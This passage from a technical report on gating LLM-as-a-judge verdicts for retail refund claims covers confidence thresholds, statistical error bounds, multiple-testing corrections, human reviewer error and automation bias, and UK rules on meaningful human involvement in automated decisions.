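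*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) tested up to 18 models on three datasets and found that stated confidence is a better signal than label probabilities on leading commercial models released after 2025. Earlier poor results for stated confidence are therefore out of date. Warning the model about overconfidence and having it debate with itself improved the signal further, with little loss of accuracy on the newer models. Li and colleagues also found that GPT-6 Astra's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.91 on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions, compared with 0.75 for the label probabilities of JEV, the cheap judge in their chain. The comparison doesn't isolate the type of signal because the models differ, but it shows that stated confidence can't be dismissed in general.

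Reordering the material is a simple way to test whether a judge's confidence is informative. Li and colleagues showed each judge 1,850 pairs of answers in both orders. JEV changed its verdict on 95 pairs, but its confidence had been 0.9 or more on only 3 of them, so a gate at 0.9 would have escalated nearly all the unstable cases. The same gate would have missed 70% of Qwen3.5 27B's reversals, which came at a confidence of at least 0.9. Averaging the two orders raised Qwen's AUROC from 0.69 to 0.83 but did not improve JEV's. A refund claim has no pair of answers to swap, but the retailer could put the delivery record before the customer's message instead of after it, or reword the question.

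Repeating a request unchanged is a weaker check. JEV gave the same verdict on all 96 repeated requests but changed 4 of 48 verdicts when the researchers paraphrased the instructions. In a test by Badshah and colleagues, asking a model whether its own first verdict was correct raised the share of cases it could decide within a 20% error target only from 5% to 7%. They got much better results by training a small add-on on labelled cases to predict whether the judge's verdict would be right. This raised the share from 4% to 44% on the same benchmark, at a stricter 10% target. The method needs access to the model's internals, which commercial providers rarely give.

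A threshold applies only to the signal and question format it was set for. Li and colleagues asked JEV the same question as a choice between two labels and as a yes/no question, and the probabilities differed by 0.055 on average. For a retailer choosing between thresholds of 0.95 and 0.975, changing the question format could matter more than the choice of threshold.

### Uncertain cases and cases outside the gate's remit

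A low score indicates that a claim is hard to decide, but it is not a reliable sign that the judge has never been tested on that kind of claim. Hendrickx and colleagues call abstaining on hard claims "ambiguity rejection" and abstaining on unfamiliar kinds of claims "novelty rejection". *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) draws the same distinction between ambiguous cases and cases with little or no training data.

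Suppose a customer writes that a coat "smells of damp" and attaches a blurred photograph. The evidence is ambiguous, so a good judge should return a middling score. More training data may not help, because the claim itself lacks information about the coat. The retailer needs a better photograph. Now suppose the retailer starts selling concert tickets, and a customer claims a refund because the support act cancelled. The judge may return "valid" with a confidence of 0.99, but nobody knows how reliable that score is, because none of the labelled claims involved tickets.

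Li and colleagues tested three judges on finding made-up statements in 200 general responses, with no source text to check against. JEV agreed with the human labels 53.5% of the time, GPT-4.1 mini 54.0% and GPT-5.4 56.0%, all close to guessing, yet their average confidence was 0.91, 0.94 and 0.96. JEV's AUROC was 0.498, so even a very strict confidence threshold would have kept about the same share of wrong verdicts as right ones.

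Hendrickx and colleagues explain that most classifiers learn how to get from a case to an answer, but not which cases are common. Such a model can't recognise an unfamiliar case, so something else has to do so before the judge runs. The retailer could add another hard rule near the top of its list that escalates any claim whose language, product type or reason for refund does not appear in the calibration set. Software can also measure how closely a claim resembles past ones and escalate the claim if none are close.

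The log should record the two reasons separately. A rise in uncertain claims may mean that the form requires too little evidence from customers. A rise in claims outside the remit means the retailer needs new labelled cases, and no threshold applies until it has them.

### How many labelled cases a threshold needs

A retailer that prefers an error target to a price list has to show that its gate meets the target. It runs the gate on a calibration set of labelled claims and counts the automatic decisions, n, and the wrong ones among them, k. It then needs an upper confidence bound, the highest error rate compatible with the sample, because the observed rate k/n can be low by chance even when the gate is bad.

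The standard method is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, which statisticians have used since 1934. For a given error rate R, the binomial distribution gives the probability of seeing k or fewer errors in n decisions. The bound is the largest R for which that probability is still at least 5%:

P(k or fewer errors in n decisions, if the true rate is R) ≥ 0.05

If the retailer sees 6 errors in 400 automatic decisions, the observed error rate is 1.5%, and the retailer can state with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 2.9%. Any higher rate would have produced 6 or fewer errors less than 5% of the time.

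With no errors, the calculation is short. The probability of n correct decisions in a row is (1 − R)^n. To support "below 1%", this has to be at most 5% when R is 1%:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The retailer therefore needs 299 automatic decisions without a single error. Each error that does occur makes the requirement considerably larger.

| Errors found | Automatic decisions needed to support "below 1%" at 95% confidence |
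|---:|---:|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

Only automatic decisions count towards n, so at 80% coverage the retailer has to label about 374 claims to get 299 automatic decisions. To support a limit of 0.25%, the figure for €2,000 claims, it would need 1,197 automatic decisions without an error. Even then, the limit would apply only to the average error rate across accepted claims, not to the rate for claims nearest the threshold.

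The accepted and rejected claims also need separate bounds if the retailer wants to make a promise about each. MAPIE's *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example from a software library, sets a target for each verdict and a third for the share of abstentions. The retailer will find rejections harder to bound, because they make up only 5% of its claims.

### Why trying many thresholds breaks the bound

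The bound holds for a threshold the retailer fixed before looking at the labels. In practice, people use the labels to compute the bound at every possible threshold, then keep the passing threshold with the highest coverage.

Each test has up to a 5% chance of passing a threshold whose true error rate is above the target, and testing more thresholds raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. If 100 unacceptable thresholds were tested independently, that chance could reach 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Real tests are far from independent, because thresholds of 0.95 and 0.951 let through almost the same claims. The true risk is therefore between 5% and 99.4%, and the stated 95% confidence no longer holds.

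The simplest repair is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds, each one has to pass at 0.05%:

n ≥ ln 0.0005 / ln 0.99 = 756.3

The requirement rises from 299 decisions without an error to 757. The larger requirement is valid however the tests overlap, but it is stricter than necessary when they overlap a great deal.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids the waste. The retailer lists its thresholds in advance from strictest to loosest, tests each at the full 5%, stops at the first failure, and keeps the last threshold that passed. If the error rate rises as the threshold falls, the retailer can end up with an unacceptable threshold only if the first unacceptable one on the list passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. However, the strictest thresholds let through few claims. With 50 automatic decisions and no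 errors, the bound is still 5.8%, so a retailer with a 1% target would fail the first test and stop. The list therefore has to begin at a threshold that lets through enough claims for a pass to be possible.

A third option is to choose the threshold on one set of labelled cases, freeze it, and compute the bound once on another set.

Jung and colleagues brought fixed-sequence testing to language models used as judges, and later work on judges that abstain builds on theirs. Their system starts with a small model, passes the case to a larger one if the small model's confidence is too low, and abstains if the last model's confidence is also too low. They measured how often different ways of choosing thresholds met the target, using 500 labelled cases for calibration, across 1,000 random splits of the data. For chatbot conversations, the target was 85% agreement with human preferences.

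| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---:|---:|
| Set GPT-4 Turbo's threshold at 0.85, taking its confidence at face value | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Take the loosest GPT-4 Turbo threshold whose observed error is below 15% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Upper bound with fixed-sequence testing, three models in turn | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The last method was set to succeed at least 90% of the time, and it did. Choosing by the observed rate succeeds about half the time, as expected if the true rate is equally likely to lie above or below the observed one. The abstentions also made sense, because people disagreed more about those pairs. In a fresh round of human annotation, an average of 90% of annotators sided with the majority on pairs the system had judged, compared with 82% on pairs where it had abstained.

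### A guarantee tested on factual questions

Badshah and colleagues applied the same bound to a judge that marks answers to factual questions as true or false, and gave it a second chance before abstaining:

1. The judge decides from its own knowledge. The software computes its uncertainty from the probabilities of "True" and "False", and keeps the verdict if the uncertainty is at or below a first threshold.
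2. Otherwise the software searches the web, adds the top three results to the judge's instructions and asks again. It keeps the new verdict if the uncertainty is at or below a second threshold.
3. Otherwise the judge abstains.

To choose the thresholds, the researchers tried every pair of uncertainty values in the calibration set and computed the Clopper–Pearson bound on the error rate among the verdicts each pair kept. Of the pairs whose bound met the target, they chose the one with the highest coverage. They tested this with four small judges, of 4 to 14 billion parameters, on two models' answers to 2,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. For each combination, they randomly split the questions in half 100 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other.

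The average error rate stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations. The gains in coverage were large. With an error target of 20% and Qwen3-8B judging its own answers, coverage on a benchmark called NQ-Open rose from 7% without the web search to 82% with it. The last column of this table shows what remains when the researchers correct for the search over thresholds:

| Benchmark | Without web search | With web search | With web search and Bonferroni correction |
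|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 5% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |

The 82% comes from the uncorrected search, so the 95% guarantee does not strictly apply to it. The version with a full guarantee decides 5% of the cases. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that neighbouring thresholds overlap so much that the correction is far too strict and the attainable coverage is much closer to 82%. They are probably right that 5% is too low, but we can't tell from their averages how high the figure should be. The guarantee is that at least 95% of calibrations will produce an acceptable gate, and the average error could be 18% even if many splits were above 20%. Counting the runs that met the target, as Jung and colleagues did, would be a more direct test.

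It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the web search. In one control, the researchers used the instructions for the second step but left the space for search results empty. Coverage on HotpotQA was 57%, compared with 5% for the first step alone and 74% with real results. About three quarters of the improvement therefore appeared without evidence from the web. The paper nevertheless states that coverage in the controls without retrieval was 7% or less, and attributes the gain to the evidence. The researchers ran no such control on NQ-Open, so much of the increase there from 7% to 82% may also not depend on the search results.

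Qwen2.5-7B produced the reference labels by checking whether each answer meant the same as the benchmark's official one. This is more sensible than requiring identical wording, which marks many correct answers as wrong, but the choice greatly affects coverage. With Qwen3-14B as the judge and a 15% target, coverage on NQ-Open was 56% with Qwen2.5-7B's labels and 0% with exact matching. The labeller, three of the four judges and one of the two models that wrote the answers also come from the same family. If they tend to make the same mistakes, some of the judge's errors will count as correct.

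For a retailer, the error targets are the larger obstacle. No refund gate could run with a 20% error target. At a target of 5%, none of the 32 combinations decided more than 21% of cases, and on NQ-Open none decided more than 1%. These were small judges, and a stronger one would do better, but a guarantee doesn't make the judge more accurate. The study also didn't include human review of the abstained cases.

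Web search results change, so thresholds chosen in one month might fail in another, but a test of this was more reassuring. The researchers repeated the searches for two benchmarks about three months later, when more than half of the pages had changed by their measure of overlap. With the old thresholds and a 20% target error rate, the error rate on HotpotQA stayed at 18% and coverage fell from 74% to 72%. The new pages evidently supported the judge about as well as the old ones. The test kept the questions the same, so it provides little evidence about how the thresholds would perform if the questions changed.

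### A threshold frozen in advance

Li and colleagues followed the third option, choosing a threshold on one set of cases and testing it on another. Using 96 pairs, they found that 0.9 was the loosest threshold at which the chain of JEV and GPT-6 was at most two percentage points less accurate than GPT-6 alone. On the 1,610 new pairs, the gate escalated 31%, which contained 85% of JEV's errors, so the chain could match the more expensive model. The chain was 1.3 points more accurate than GPT-6 on the mostly ordinary questions and 0.7 points less accurate on the hard ones, though the second difference could be due to chance.

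The same procedure failed when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-6. It set the threshold at 0.7, and the chain lost 4.8 points on the hard questions, more than twice the permitted loss. Only 32 of the 96 selection pairs were hard questions, too few to reveal the problem.

The researchers' answer was a more cautious rule. For each labelled case, let d be 1 if the chain is right and GPT-6 wrong, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 otherwise. A threshold passes if:

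average of d − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02

Here s is the standard deviation of d, and n is the number of labelled cases. The left side is a lower confidence bound, so a threshold passes only if a pessimistic estimate of the loss is at most two points. On 100 pairs from one new source, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points and would have passed on the average alone. Its lower bound was −4.3 points, so the rule selected 0.95 instead, which lost no points.

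The researchers repeatedly drew small sets of labelled pairs from their data, chose a threshold on each set and scored it on the remaining pairs. Thresholds chosen by the average broke the two-point limit in 40% to 50% of draws, however many labels were used. Thresholds chosen by the lower bound broke it in about 5% of draws with 96 labels, and in 0.6% when each of the two benchmarks had its own threshold. About 100 labels are therefore enough to be useful if the retailer chooses the threshold by the lower bound. Live results could be worse, because the rule tries several thresholds without a correction and the simulation drew every sample from the same pool.

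The live test was deliberately difficult. It used 570 new pairs from two sources on which JEV was weak, with 100 further pairs from each for choosing a threshold. The researchers fixed the whole procedure before calling any model. JEV alone was right on 76.1% of pairs, while GPT-6 and the chain were each right on 90.2%. The chain escalated 74% of the pairs, so it still cost 76% as much as GPT-6. In hindsight, a threshold of 0.9 would have reduced the cost to 62% of GPT-6's and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. The threshold used was more cautious because only 100 labels per source were available for choosing it.

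All these rules limit the loss relative to GPT-6, not the error rate itself. The chain matched GPT-6 exactly and was still wrong on nearly 10% of the pairs. About 100 labels would not be nearly enough for a retailer to claim an error rate "below 1%".

### Where confidence misleads

The scheme depends on the judge being unsure when it is wrong. Li and colleagues found that this can fail when the wrong answer is written more elaborately than the right one. On such pairs, 7.9% of JEV's verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong, compared with 1.5% on pairs where the right answer was the more elaborate one. A threshold of 0.99 removed most of the confident errors but meant escalating 76% of the pairs. Confidence was also a poor guide to correctness on questions about whether a text followed exact formatting instructions, with an AUROC of 0.57.

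A calibration set of ordinary refund claims will contain few polished false ones, so a threshold that works on that set may let polished false claims through with high confidence.

Some confident errors are errors in the labels. From a subset of 990 cases, a member of the research team examined every one that JEV or GPT-6 had apparently got wrong, without seeing the official labels or the judges' verdicts. This review supported the labels on the hard questions. The two models disagreed on 69 of them, and the reviewer sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one. On 240 answers from a factual benchmark, the evidence did not support the labels in 24 of the 26 cases that both models had apparently got wrong. With corrected labels, JEV's accuracy on those 240 answers was 95.8% and GPT-6's was 98.3%.

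Wrong labels limit how low a measured error rate can go. If 2% of the retailer's reference labels are wrong, a gate that decides every claim correctly will still show 2% errors on the calibration set. No threshold could then support an error rate "below 1%", and the retailer would escalate more and more claims to avoid "errors" that were really its own staff's labelling mistakes. It is therefore worth checking the labels of confident "errors" before tightening a threshold. The check should also include some cases where the judge and the label agree, because checking only disagreements can only improve the judge's record.

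### What a guaranteed threshold covers

Suppose the retailer calibrates its gate correctly and can state with 95% confidence that no more than 2% of its automatic decisions are wrong. The 95% refers to the calibration procedure. If many retailers used this procedure, at least 95% of them would have a gate that met its target, and the rest would unknowingly miss it because of an unlucky sample.

The 2% is an average over all automatic decisions, so an individual customer's risk can be higher, and one group of claims can have a much higher error rate than the rest. Claims just above the threshold can also be wrong so often that, by Chow's rule, a person should have reviewed them. A retailer that knows its costs can use both methods, setting the thresholds from those costs and checking the result with a bound.

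The statement holds for claims drawn from the same source as the calibration set and assessed by the same version of the judge. In the earlier example, a rise in prevalence from 10% to 40% raised the selective error rate from 1.5% to 4.0%, and a fraud ring could cause such a rise in prevalence within a month. Some shifts do no harm. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from another, their system still met its target more than 90% of the time, but they had to label cases from the second group to establish this.

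Finally, the guarantee covers only the claims the gate decides, not the 2,000 a month that go to reviewers. The cost calculation assumed that reviewers are always right. If they were wrong on 5% of those claims, they would add 100 mistakes a month to the gate's 120.

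## Human review as part of the gate

Reviewers have an error rate, just as the judge does. If they wrongly decide 10% of the escalated claims, valid and invalid alike, they add 200 mistakes a month to the gate's 120.

| True status of the claim | Gate accepts | Reviewers accept | Gate rejects | Reviewers reject | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Valid | 7,440 | 1,350 | 60 | 150 | 210 |
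| Invalid | 60 | 50 | 440 | 450 | 110 |
| All claims | 7,500 | 1,400 | 500 | 600 | 320 |

The whole-process error rate is 320 / 10,000, or 3.2%. The retailer can also get this figure from the rates alone:

coverage × selective error rate + (1 − coverage) × reviewer error rate

= 0.80 × 1.5% + 0.20 × 10% = 3.2%

False acceptances rise from 60 to 110, or 11% of invalid claims. False rejections rise from 60 to 210, or 2.3% of valid ones. Reviewers handle a fifth of the claims and make more than 60% of the mistakes. They get the claims on which the judge was unsure, so their higher error rate doesn't show that they are worse than the judge.

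The 10% is an assumption, though courts provide some evidence that careful professionals make mistakes at a similar rate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt collection cases in Los Angeles. In each case, the court had granted a default judgment, a ruling for the creditor when the debtor hasn't responded. They found that 4% of the cases had a major defect that should have prevented the judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. The audit covered only granted requests, so it can't show how often the court wrongly refused one.

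The retailer can measure its reviewers' error rate by giving a random sample of the claims they decided to experienced staff, who investigate each claim fully without seeing the earlier decision. If they find 20 mistakes in 200 claims, the observed rate is 10% and the upper confidence bound is about 14%. If the reviewers' true rate were 14%, the error rate of the whole process would be 4.0%. The retailer should also record how many of the mistakes were false acceptances, because these affect where the thresholds belong far more than other mistakes do.

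### Thresholds for a reviewer who makes mistakes

Chow's rule, which picks the action with the lowest expected cost, gave an escalation band from 2.5% to 75% when reviewers were always right. With a 10% error rate, the price of escalating a claim includes the reviewer's possible mistakes. As before, p is the probability that the claim is invalid, a false acceptance costs €200, a false rejection €20 and a review €5:

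accept: 200 × p

reject: 20 × (1 − p)

escalate: 5 + 0.1 × 200 × p + 0.1 × 20 × (1 − p) = 7 + 18p

Accepting is cheaper than escalating if 200p < 7 + 18p, so p must be below 7/182, or 3.8%. Rejecting is cheaper if 20 × (1 − p) < 7 + 18p, so p must be above 13/38, or 34%. For any false acceptance cost a, false rejection cost r, review cost c and reviewer error rate e, the two limits are:

accept below (c + e × r) / ((1 − e) × a + e × r)

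reject above ((1 − e) × r − c) / (e × a + (1 − e) × r)

The band shrinks because a fallible review is worth less than a perfect one. At these prices, it disappears once reviewers are wrong about 36% of the time. Almost all of the drop in the upper limit from 75% to 34% comes from invalid claims that reviewers let through. If reviewers caught every invalid claim but still refused 10% of valid ones, the upper limit would be 72%.

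With an upper limit of 34%, the cheapest action for a claim with a 40% chance of being invalid is to reject it automatically, even though the claim is more likely valid than not and the judge would presumably call it "valid". The retailer should take this as a warning about its price list. If it counts the customer's loss of €60 as well as its own €20, the band runs from 6.9% to 73%.

The threshold that minimizes cost can also differ from the one that minimizes mistakes. Of the 400 accepted claims nearest the threshold, 20 were invalid. If the gate escalated all 400, reviewers would wrongly accept 2 of the invalid claims and wrongly reject 38 of the valid ones. Mistakes would double from 20 to 40, but the cost would fall from €4,000 to €3,160. A retailer that tightens its gate to save money may therefore have to publish a higher error rate.

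### How many claims the reviewers can handle

A review costs €5 if it takes ten minutes and staff cost €30 an hour. The workload is then:

claims × escalation rate × minutes per claim / 60 = 10,000 × 0.20 × 10 / 60 = 333 hours a month

Three reviewers who each spend 120 hours a month on claims can review 2,160 claims in their combined 360 hours, so they can handle an escalation rate of up to 21.6%. If one of them leaves, the other two can review 1,440 at the same pace, which leaves 560 of the month's 2,000 escalated claims. The effect on the error rate depends on what the retailer does with those 560. The table's figures rest on the assumption that a quarter of them are invalid, the same share as among escalated claims generally. The 15% error rate for hurried reviews is a guess.

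| What the retailer does | Wrong final decisions | Whole-process error rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Holds the 560 claims until staff can review them | 320 | 3.2% |
| Pays the 560 claims without review | 404 | 4.0% |
| Has staff review all 2,000 in 7.2 minutes each, with 15% wrong | 420 | 4.2% |
| Rejects the 560 claims without review | 684 | 6.8% |

Paying the claims produces fewer errors than rejecting them, but the false acceptances cost the retailer €28,000, while refusing 420 honest customers costs €8,400. The retailer therefore has a financial reason to reject the claims, even though that option has the highest error rate. Holding the claims is the only option that doesn't change the error rate, and it works for a few weeks at most unless the retailer hires somebody. Managers may also be tempted to clear the queue by lowering the acceptance threshold, but that would create a different gate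 whose error rate nobody has measured.

The Los Angeles court sends up to 30,000 debt collection requests a year to staff, who check each one against more than a dozen requirements. They spend an average of four minutes on each case, though the files average about 55 pages. Law students whom Worledge and colleagues trained to apply the same requirements took 14.1 minutes per case. At that pace, 30,000 cases would take 7,050 hours a year instead of 2,000. The researchers attribute the court's mistakes largely to this shortage of time, which is plausible, but their audit didn't compare hurried reviews with unhurried ones.

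The Tech Policy Press opinion article *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* argues that human review can never keep up with automated decisions, and that an organisation with enough staff to review everything properly would not need the machine. This is a good argument against having a person review every automated decision. It doesn't apply to a gate that escalates 20% of cases, as long as the organisation has enough staff to review that 20% and the extra cases in bad months.

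### When reviewers see the verdict first

People who see a machine's answer tend to rely on it too much and to discount evidence against it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and says the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and the reviewer's accountability. A survey of safeguards, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

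Measurements of this influence depend on what is counted. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. It also reports that judges in a trial of a risk assessment tool followed the tool's recommendations 70% of the time. The 7% counts only changed predictions, while the 70% includes cases in which the judge would have made the same decision without the tool. The retailer needs to know how often a reviewer confirms a wrong verdict, which neither figure measures.

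Let w be the share of escalated claims on which the judge's verdict is wrong, f the share of those wrong verdicts that reviewers confirm, and g the share of right verdicts that they overturn. Then:

reviewer error rate = w × f + (1 − w) × g

Suppose that reviewers who see the judge's verdict confirm 30% of wrong verdicts and overturn 3% of right ones, and that reviewers who don't see it are wrong on 10% of claims. If the judge is wrong on 10% of claims, showing the verdict lowers the reviewers' error rate from 10% to 5.7%. If the judge is wrong on 40%, showing it raises their error rate to 13.8%. Showing the verdict makes no difference to their error rate when the judge is wrong on about 26% of claims.

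This matters because a gate escalates the cases on which the judge is least reliable. An experiment on an ordinary mix of cases, where the machine is usually right, will tend to overstate how much the verdict would help the retailer's reviewers. Crosman (2026) reports in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders worry about bored staff missing mistakes by models that are right most of the time. A more difficult mix may reduce this risk, because reviewers who regularly find the judge wrong have more reason to stay alert.

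Help from a machine can still improve human decisions. *Man and machine* describes a 2019 experiment in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendation made more accurate predictions than people who didn't, but less accurate ones than the algorithm alone. In a more recent controlled study by Worledge and colleagues, 66 law students reviewed the Los Angeles debt cases with or without an AI assistant. For each legal requirement, the assistant recommended an answer and highlighted the supporting passages in the documents. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. On requirements that involved a long search through the documents, the assistant reduced errors by up to 62%.

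The highlighting probably mattered. Earlier experiments that the researchers cite found that free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, while explanations that pointed to checkable evidence could make them less likely to. The students also had more time than court staff, and a clerk with four minutes per case might accept the recommendation without opening the passage.

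For refund claims, the best starting point is therefore to show the reviewer the delivery record and the relevant part of the customer's message, but hide the verdict and confidence score until the reviewer has entered a decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends an independent judgement first, written reasons whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees with the verdict, a manageable workload, and audits of a sample of agreements. Hiding the verdict may reduce the time saved, so the retailer should test it. *ComplLLM* (2026) offers a suitable design, in which each participant judged whether replies in 28 online conversations were toxic, sometimes with no help, sometimes with only an AI's verdict and sometimes with a description of features to look for. The retailer could do the same with old claims whose correct outcomes it knows, including plenty that the judge got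 wrong.

Reviewers' decisions need the same protection if the retailer reuses them as reference labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) warns that people who check a language model's suggestions may confirm any plausible one. A judge scored against those labels would look more accurate than it is.

A second reviewer is another possible remedy. Suppose two people decide each escalated claim separately, and a third settles any disagreement. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the final decision is wrong in:

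0.1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 2.8% of claims

Double review cuts the reviewers' mistakes from 200 to 56 and the error rate of the whole process from 3.2% to 1.8%. Each claim needs an average of 2.18 reviews. The extra reviews cost €11,800 a month, and avoiding mistakes saves the retailer €9,360. Double review loses money if only the retailer's costs count, but it pays for itself if the €60 loss to each wrongly refused customer counts too. As with panels of judges, the calculation depends on reviewers making mistakes independently. Reviewers who have all seen the same wrong verdict are likely to make the same mistake.

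### A system that learned when to escalate

*Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues that oversight in public services depends partly on the reviewers' competence and partly on which outputs go to them, since even good reviewers can't correct a case that never reaches them. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the choice of which cases go to reviewers in content moderation. A language model decided whether a text or video broke a policy. It could also answer that the evidence was inconclusive or that the policy didn't cover the case. A small statistical model then predicted whether the language model was right, using the probabilities of the possible answers, the stated confidence and the "inconclusive" flags. If the predicted chance of being right fell below a threshold, the system escalated the case to a reviewer.

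The flags are also useful for routing work. Cases with too little evidence go to senior reviewers, and gaps in the policy go to the people who write it.

The researchers estimated the cost of an undetected error from the business a company loses when errors drive customers away, and set the cost of a review at about 64% of that. They chose the threshold on separate validation data and tested it on about 900 decisions on texts, 150 of which the language model had got wrong. With GPT-4o mini, the system escalated 148 decisions, and the reported cost was $38. Trusting every verdict cost $127, and the best simple threshold on the model's own probabilities cost $132.

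These savings are much too large, because the cost formula counts the benefit of a caught error twice:

cost = m × (errors trusted) + (v − m) × (errors escalated) + v × (right verdicts escalated)

Here m is the cost of an undetected error and v is the cost of a review. An error that a reviewer catches should therefore cost v. The formula already leaves out m for caught errors, but then it also subtracts m. A system that escalated all 150 errors and nothing else would have a negative cost, even though the 150 reviews cost money.

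The published figures are detailed enough for an approximate correction. If 150 errors cost $127, one error costs about $0.85 and one review about $0.54. GPT-4o mini's reported cost then implies that about 100 of the 148 escalated verdicts were wrong. The other 50 errors cost $42 and the reviews $80, which comes to $123 after rounding. The same calculation gives these results for four of the seven models tested on texts:

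| Model | Share escalated | Reported cost | Corrected cost | Cost of trusting every verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o mini | 16% | $38 | $123 | $127 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 18% | $41 | $128 | $127 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 24% | $45 | $143 | $127 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25% | $77 | $164 | $127 |

At these prices, escalation roughly broke even for the best models and lost money for the others. This fits Chow's rule, under which a gate with two possible verdicts should never escalate if a review costs more than half as much as an error. The formula assumes that reviewers catch every error and never overturn a correct verdict, so the real result would be somewhat worse.

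The learned predictor still looks useful. For GPT-4o mini, the best simple threshold has a corrected cost of about $219 because it escalated 331 decisions, most of which the model had got right. On the harder set of videos, the predictor lowered the reported cost for some models and made no difference for others, such as Qwen3 14B. The price ratio is also unusual. A review costs the retailer 2.5% as much as a false acceptance and 25% as much as a false rejection, so the retailer can profitably escalate many claims that the moderation system should have left alone.

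### What counts as human involvement in law

UK data protection law places extra duties on "solely automated" decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, sets out what it looks for in draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person involved should:

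- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should meet these conditions for every decision before it takes effect, and the organisation should record what the reviewer did. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions still have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement in its decisions. If the retailer served British customers, its 8,000 automatic decisions would therefore be solely automated, however carefully staff handled the other 2,000.

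A refund decision may not be significant enough for the duties to apply. The guidance points to effects on a person's finances, so refusing a €2,000 claim is more likely to qualify than refusing a €20 one. An organisation that can't reliably tell which customers a decision would seriously affect should apply the safeguards to all of them. Some hard rules may fall outside the law altogether. When a system automatically applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, the ICO doesn't treat the result as a decision by the system. The retailer's rule against refunding the same order twice looks similar, but the judge's assessment of a customer's message does not.

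Escalated cases can also fail the test. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes an employer whose software rated job applicants red, amber or green. The manager was supposed to review every score but concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. Reviewers of refund claims could easily do the same if their screen sorted claims by the judge's score. Data Protection Report's 2019 summary of the regulator's views, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, adds that organisations should watch for reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they assessed the case.

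The ICO is consulting on its draft guidance and will use it to inform a statutory code of practice, according to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026). *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's view that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". In Crick's summary of the committee's test, reviewers need enough information and independence to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and time to act on that view. The committee's recommendations have no legal force, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on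 Human Rights* reports that the government's deadline to respond passed without any commitments.

A more basic objection is that people may be unable to do what these rules require. In a 2022 review of 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms, cited by Crick, Green argues that such policies often assume abilities that people don't reliably have, and can give false reassurance about a flawed system. An organisation can answer this only with figures on its own reviewers' performance. The EU's data protection supervisor offers a suitable standard in EDPS (2025), which defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions.

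The retailer can check this with the 200 escalated claims that its experienced staff reinvestigated. Suppose the judge was wrong on 50 of them, and the reviewers made their 20 mistakes by confirming 12 of those wrong verdicts and overturning 8 right ones. Review then reduced the error rate from 25% to 10%, so it was meaningful by the supervisor's definition. If the reviewers had confirmed 45 of the wrong verdicts and still overturned 8 right ones, they would have made 53 mistakes, and the retailer would have done better to follow the judge.

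## How abstentions should count in an error rate

Reviewers eventually decide the 2,000 claims that the gate escalates each month. An error rate for the automatic stage alone can leave those claims out, count them as correct, count them as wrong, or count each one as half an error. Let W be the number of wrong automatic decisions (120), A the number of abstentions (2,000), D the number of automatic decisions (8,000) and N the total number of claims (10,000).

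| Treatment of abstentions | Formula | Errors, all claims | Invalid claims accepted | Valid claims rejected |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Left out | W / D | 1.5% | 12% | 0.8% |
| Counted as correct | W / N | 1.2% | 6% | 0.7% |
| Counted as half an error | (W + A/2) / N | 11.2% | 31% | 9.0% |
| Counted as wrong | (W + A) / N | 21.2% | 56% | 17.3% |

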